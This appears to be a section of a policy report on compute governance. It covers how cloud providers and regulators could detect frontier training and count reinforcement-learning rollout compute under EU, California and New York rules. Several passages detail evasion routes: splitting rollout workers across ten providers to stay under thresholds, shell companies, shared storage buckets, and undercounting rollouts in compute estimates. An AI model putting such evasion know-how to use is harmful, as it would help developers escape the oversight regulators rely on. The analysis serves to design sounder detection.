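Under the scheme that Heim and colleagues propose, cloud providers would do for AI roughly what banks do against money laundering. They would secure their machines, keep records, verify what large customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Checking a customer's work would go roughly as follows:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it rents out that could train a frontier model efficiently.
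2. It measures how known jobs behave on each configuration, then sets thresholds or fits a classifier.
3. It verifies the identity of any customer who wants such a configuration and asks what the customer will use it for.
4. It classifies the customer's work automatically, compares the result with the customer's answer, and investigates if the classifier is unsure.

The provider would also estimate how many operations a customer's jobs used, which is called compute accounting. The simplest estimate multiplies the combined peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time. This gives an upper limit for any one job, even if the provider doesn't know what the job was.

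Rollout workers don't need the large, fast clusters that pretraining does, so their hardware may never appear on the list in step 1. In step 4, a customer generating rollouts can truthfully answer "inference", so the form would need a question about whether anyone will train on the output. The provider often couldn't check the answer, but a regulator could later punish a customer who lied.

The United States briefly had part of such a scheme. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed, if its network ran faster than 100 gigabits a second. Rollout workers don't need such a network if the model fits on a single server, so a developer could have built a very large group of them without meeting this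 definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order also led the Commerce Department to propose a customer-identification rule in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models. The rule doesn't seem to have become final. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives in January 2026, would let the department control foreigners' remote use of restricted chips much as it controls chip exports. It doesn't seem to be in force either. One advantage of a rule about who may use a chip is that it can work without anyone classifying the computation.

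### When a developer splits a run

A developer could avoid a reporting threshold by dividing a training run among accounts or cloud companies, just as a bank customer can avoid a report by breaking a large payment into small ones, a practice known as structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators could probably still detect the divided run. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each knows its customers, and that all share records of large jobs.

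In their method, each provider first sorts its own jobs by total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds the thresholds for all three counts as "training", one that exceeds only one or two as "potentially training", and the rest as "non-training". A second program then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, along with those that ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data. If the sum is too large, an inspector investigates.

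The method doesn't need a precise classifier, and disguising a training job doesn't help much, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation the job needs. Seferis and Fist say the method could fail if the parts of a run could work with almost no communication, which they regard as a possible future advance in decentralized training.

Rollout workers, which exchange nothing with one another, already come close. Suppose a developer needs 4,000 H100s for rollouts over four weeks and rents 400 from each of ten providers. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, each share could perform at most

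400 × 10¹⁵ × 2.4 million seconds ≈ 9.7 × 10²³ operations

Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of about 10²⁴ operations for a single job, so each share falls just below it. Their speed threshold should be low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three years. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that is about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 1,000 H100s at full speed, so 400 H100s are well below this threshold too. If the servers also send each other little data, every provider labels its share "non-training" and no share reaches the second program.

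Larger shares would get the label "potentially training", but so would any chatbot service of the same size. The program would then check whether the data passing between the labeled jobs exceeds a threshold. Seferis and Fist would set that threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude as a safety margin. For a trillion-parameter model and 1,000 updates, the product is 2,000 terabytes, and dividing it by a thousand gives a threshold of 2 terabytes. Compressed updates of about 20 gigabytes each would add up to 20 terabytes per copy of the model, about ten times the threshold.

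The volume of data would therefore look suspicious, but the workers may fetch all of it from a storage bucket without ever contacting each other or the trainer. The program would then have to treat a shared bucket as a link between jobs. That might work for a private bucket, but doing the same for a public model library would link thousands of unrelated customers.

Their argument still holds fairly well for the trainer, which can't be split into independent pieces so easily, but it has limits there too. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated pretraining on groups of at most 16 H100s, or equivalent, joined by ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. A developer could reach 10²⁵ operations this way with about $31 million of hardware, and 10²⁶ with about $3.8 billion. Rahman chose pretraining because it is the hardest phase to distribute, and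 reinforcement learning should be easier.

A simple fix would be to add up all the compute a customer rents, whatever the jobs look like. This would catch the ten shares of 400 chips if the developer rented them all under its own name, but not if it used ten shell companies. For a treaty between rival states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud provider's seemingly separate customers may all be working for one actor. Identity checks would then have to establish who ultimately controls each company, as banks try to do for risky clients.

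*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliably classifying workloads that have been split up as an open challenge. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), many small, scattered inference deployments may together use as much compute as a single frontier deployment without any of them crossing a detection threshold.

### Which legal thresholds count rollouts

Several rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations, so it matters whether that number includes rollouts.

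| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Do rollouts count? | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Yes, on the most natural reading of the Commission's guidelines | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Probably, since computing for reinforcement learning counts | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Probably, if courts read it like SB 53 | Signed, due to apply from January 2027 |
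| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ for pretraining, 10²³ for fine-tuning | Unclear from the limits alone | A proposal that no government has adopted |

The European rules are the most detailed. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The operation count is "cumulative", and a recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities it includes.

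The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If they train on generated data that isn't public, they have to include the forward passes that produced it, as well as those that produced data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

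The annex doesn't mention rollouts by name, but they fit this description closely. The model generates them, they are usually private, and developers often discard many of them. A rollout would therefore count even if no trainer used it, so there would be no need to trace each one.

Providers don't have to count compute used for evaluations, reward model training, failed experiments with synthetic data, or the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data. So the same forward pass counts if it produces a rollout but can be left out if it is part of an evaluation. Read literally, the exemption for public synthetic data might also let a developer leave out its rollouts by publishing them.

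The guidelines don't clearly settle whether a company that trains on its customers' conversations has to count the compute used to generate the answers in them. The recital refers to activities "prior to deployment", but such a company has already released an earlier version of the model. It would also have generated those answers without the training.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission, would count any computation that directly updates the final model or creates inputs that depend on its current state. Rollouts would count under the second condition because they lose much of their value for training once the policy changes. A standard data set would not, because other developers can reuse it.

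The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Act won't take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

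California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. Its definition of training compute covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The ordinary meaning of "computing for reinforcement learning" includes rollouts, because reinforcement learning requires them. But the law has no equivalent of the Commission's example about discarded samples, so a developer might argue that discarded samples don't count. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure, and lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law.

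According to Rahman, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning above 10²³. It would also require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would cover many rollout workers regardless of their workload. The fine-tuning limit is low enough that a run's legality could depend on whether rollouts count toward it.

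A regulator cannot tell from any of this whether a reported number is right. Ansari notes that the EU, the US order and the UK's voluntary approach all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

### How much a trainer-only count misses

Suppose a developer, or an inspector who looks only for gradients, counts the trainer's operations and ignores the workers'. For a model with N active weights, the earlier rule of thumb gives 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it. If the trainer uses a fraction f of the generated tokens, and uses each of them once, the rollouts' share of all operations is

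2N / (2N + 6N × f) = 2 / (2 + 6f)

This is 25% if the trainer uses everything and 57% if it uses a quarter.

The share of chip time is larger, because decoding uses the arithmetic units so poorly. To illustrate, assume that chips achieve 5% of their peak speed during generation and 40% during training. The time for each step is proportional to its operations divided by this utilization, so the rollouts' share of chip time is

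(2 / 0.05) / (2 / 0.05 + 6f / 0.40) = 40 / (40 + 15f)

| Share of generated tokens used for training | Rollouts' share of operations | Rollouts' share of chip time | True total, if the trainer's operations are 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 25% | 73% | 1.33 |
| 40% | 45% | 87% | 1.83 |
| 25% | 57% | 91% | 2.33 |
| 10% | 77% | 96% | 4.33 |

The Qwen3 run described earlier discarded 60% of its rollouts, which would put it near the second row if those were of average length. Its workers had 75% of the GPUs, and Beam's had roughly 80% to 84%, so the assumed utilization figures give plausible results. The formula leaves out the processing of prompts and tool outputs. It also overstates the rollouts' share if the trainer goes over the same tokens several times. With two passes over every token, the share of operations falls from 25% to 14%.

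Whether omitting rollout compute matters legally depends on the rest of the model's training. Suppose a model's pretraining takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and in the reinforcement learning that follows, the trainer performs another 2 × 10²⁴ and uses a quarter of the generated tokens. Without rollouts, the total is 8 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold. The rollouts add 2.7 × 10²⁴ and bring it to 1.07 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The European Commission allows providers' estimates to be off by up to 30% of the reported figure, but here the true total is 33% higher. If reinforcement learning were a much smaller part of the training, the error from omitting rollouts would be within that margin.

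A developer could make this mistake without meaning to. The Commission offers a standard shortcut for estimating training compute,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If D covers only the tokens that reached the trainer, the result leaves out all the rollouts. For reinforcement learning, a better version would be

C ≈ 6 × P × (tokens trained on) + 2 × P × (tokens generated)

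The Commission's other method uses hardware data, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. It includes the workers if the developer lists them, but using the trainer's 40% utilization for workers that achieve 5% would overstate their operations eightfold.

Erben and colleagues recommend reporting the results of both methods and using their geometric mean, because the methods tend to go wrong in different ways. A large gap between the results would justify a closer look. In 23 published estimates, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a missing 25% could look like ordinary disagreement, while a missing 77% should be noticeable.

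Generation can take an even larger share of the computing than it typically does for language models. In AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and training on it took 10¹¹. Counting only the trainer's work would have missed more than 99% of the computing. The program searched through many possible continuations before every move, which ordinary rollouts don't do. A developer that added heavy search to its rollouts would also increase generation's share.

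The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues for a narrower count in its *Issue Brief*. It proposes leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model doesn't include what they learned. Discarded rollouts, however, can still affect the final model, because developers often generate extra rollouts so that they can select the useful ones for training. There is a better case for leaving out rollouts lost to a broken sandbox, which contribute nothing, but separating them from rollouts discarded during selection would require much more detailed records.

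### How many flags would be wrong

A provider could try to correct the developer's count by looking for training itself, but even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when most chips are doing something else. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, of which 1% are training, a detector that catches 98.9% of training chips and wrongly flags 3.06% of the others would flag about 989 training chips and 3,029 others. Those are about the error rates of Rahman and Tajdari's detector in their own tests.

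1,000 × 0.989 = 989 correct flags

99,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,029 false flags

989 / (989 + 3,029) ≈ 25%

Only about a quarter of the flags are correct. For nine in ten to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.11% of the other chips.

A detector for rollouts would probably do worse, because evaluations, batch jobs and coding agents can look very similar to rollouts. Nobody has published error rates for such a detector, so the last two rows below assume, for illustration only, that it finds 80% of rollout workers and wrongly flags 10% of other chips.

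| Detector | Chips of the kind it looks for | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 1,000 of 100,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| Training | 10,000 of 100,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| Rollouts (invented error rates) | 1,000 of 100,000 | 800 | 9,900 | 7% |
| Rollouts (invented error rates) | 10,000 of 100,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |

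In a cloud region popular with AI laboratories, more than 1% of chips could well be generating rollouts, and that higher base rate would make more of the detector's flags correct. In a region used mostly by ordinary businesses, the share of chips generating rollouts might be close to zero.

Checking again would also help, but a batch job that looks like training at noon will probably still look like training an hour later. Requiring two flags in a row would raise the share of correct flags from 25% to 91% only if the training detector's errors were independent. A provider could learn more by asking the customer, and one question can cover a job that set off hundreds of flags.

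Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high, given the possible consequences of a report to a regulator. Seferis and Fist would rather have unnecessary inspections than miss a dangerous run, and they expect few of them because only a few companies can afford frontier training. That position is reasonable for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, but it doesn't apply as well to rollouts, because a detector would have to examine inference machines of all sizes, which many unrelated businesses use.

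### Disclosures from the developer's own logs

The developer, unlike the cloud provider, usually knows which machines are generating rollouts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use their chips and let an outside auditor check the figures, so that a deliberate slowdown of AI development can be verified. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities, while one that is slowing down uses 20% for that and 51% to serve customers.

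The scheme has four steps. The company logs all its work in GPU-hours, along with the user, chip type and time. For inference, it also records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It then converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the work into what improves capabilities and what doesn't. Next, it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it classified as unrelated to capabilities. Finally, the auditor verifies the disclosure.

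Dean and Larsen classify rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. Rollouts that help train more capable models still count toward the key total, capabilities work. Answers generated for customers and then used for training go in a separate "trained on" category, which accounts for 2% of the computing in their example.

This scheme solves two problems that sensors can't. It records the purpose of each computation, so the auditor doesn't have to infer it from power or traffic. It also counts chip time instead of operations, so rollouts make up at least 73% of the total in the illustration above, rather than 25%.

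The entry on training can be wrong even if the company keeps its log honestly. If the company later decides to train on a stored answer, it has to correct the old entry and possibly a disclosure it has already published. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no transcript, so an auditor can't compare the answer with the training data, though the agreement should also make it harder for the company to train on that answer.

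Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because the company would have strong reasons to cheat. Executives could lie, or employees could hide work from them. The company could also label capabilities work as something else or use another firm's computing. A developer could easily do the latter by buying rollouts from an inference company whose chips aren't in the developer's log. Dean and Larsen want the company to state explicitly that it doesn't mislabel capabilities work or use another firm's computing, ideally in a document that carries legal liability, such as its financial reports.

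They estimate that additional measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tries to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total computing, the error is tolerable for a 50% limit on capabilities work but serious for a 10% limit.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor has to confirm both that the visible chips did what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs both checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. For rollouts, ruling out hidden chips is probably the harder check, since they can be far from the trainer and belong to someone else.

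An auditor could compare the trainer's records with the output of the logged workers. If the records show that the trainer received 10 trillion distinct tokens of rollouts, but the logged workers can account for only 6 trillion, the other 4 trillion came from somewhere else. This comparison needs no new sensor, but the auditor has to see the trainer's records and trust them.

### Other things to regulate

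A regulator could set a limit on a customer's total computing, regardless of what each job is for. It would then not need to distinguish rollouts from customer service. This is the easiest option for a cloud provider because the bill already contains most of the data, but it also catches many companies that train nothing. A customer that rents about 3,200 H100s for a year could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations, even if it only runs a chatbot. A total is therefore more useful for choosing which customers to question than for deciding which ones broke a rule.

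Rahman recommends requiring registration for any cluster that exceeds a limit on either memory or speed. Adding the memory limit should cover more rollout workers, because every copy of a large model needs enough memory to hold it, however slowly it runs. For the same reason, it would also cover ordinary inference servers.

The trainer is the better target for monitoring because existing detectors are much better at finding it than they are likely to be at finding rollout workers. In the illustration above, the trainer also performs most of the operations as long as it uses more than a third of the generated tokens. Someone who measures the trainer's operations can also estimate how many went into rollouts. If every token the trainer uses is newly generated and used only once, generation took at least a third as many operations as training, and more if the developer discarded some tokens.

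This approach works best when the regulator has authority wherever the trainer is, and it can't support a rule that restricts rollout generation itself.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests detecting training by monitoring whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing, and estimates that this could be ready in less than three years. Rollout workers also receive new weights throughout a run, so the same monitor could detect them too. It would have to avoid flagging ordinary model releases, and it would miss data generated by a fixed model.

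Regulators could target capabilities or companies instead. A capability rule could apply to any model that passes certain tests, however its developer trained it. The EU already partly allows this, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than its training compute. Erben and colleagues still defend compute thresholds as a first filter, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins but can't test a model until it exists. But they acknowledge that the link between training compute and capability is weakening as more of the improvement comes from methods such as reinforcement learning.

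A broader version would regulate developers according to the risk they create. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says this approach would be ideal if implemented well, because it rewards companies for choosing safer methods. It also warns that risk assessments are subjective, so a hostile or incompetent government could misuse them more easily than a rule about compute.

Rules can also apply to the company as a whole. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Once a rule like this covers a company, a regulator can demand its records without first proving what any machine was doing. A secret project or a well-funded newcomer with no revenue would escape those duties, so regulators would still need to search for hidden runs.

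### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers have good reasons not to want their provider studying their work, but Heim and colleagues argue that the data that providers already collect is mostly enough to recognize large-scale training. They would exempt small customers from this scrutiny, and providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

That reply is weaker for rollouts. The most informative signs, such as repeated prompts and shared downloads, reveal much more about a customer's business than a power reading does. A search for rollout workers would also have to cover smaller customers. A regulator that uses only billing data will protect privacy better but miss more rollout workers.

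Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft, under a foreign intelligence law, to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A foreign customer might reasonably expect that reports collected for AI safety would also be used for other purposes, and move to a provider in a country with no reporting rule. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report an allied country's customers to that country's own government. They also want common international standards, so that customers gain less by moving.

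Confidential computing could reduce the conflict between verifying workloads and protecting customers' privacy. Some chips can run a customer's program in a sealed area and sign a statement about it without showing the provider the code or data. A customer might use this to prove that it ran one fixed model throughout the month. That would show that most ordinary servers weren't rollout workers for reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't rule out their producing synthetic data. Heim and colleagues caution that such methods still need testing in real operations.

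The European Commission's rule on discarded data makes generated data easier to track. Developers object that tracking is impractical because they filter and mix the data many times before training, and much of it never reaches the final model. But if everything generated for training counts, a developer only has to log tokens when it generates them, without following what happens to each one. Reinforcement learning systems already record which version of the policy produced each rollout, so much of the necessary data should exist.

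Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of a model's training compute. A developer whose reinforcement learning is a small final step would then not have to count its rollouts. A developer that spends most of its compute on reinforcement learning would, but it already pays for those GPU-hours and has its own reasons to track how they are used.

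Outside audits would cost more, particularly if the auditor has to search for hidden machines. The expense is easier to justify for a few companies with tens of thousands of chips each than for every business that rents a server. The expense is also hardest to avoid where the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google, because there is no independent cloud provider's bill to compare with the developer's report. Heim and colleagues want additional outside scrutiny in such cases and suggest a whistleblower scheme, since the employees who run the rollout workers know what the machines are for.
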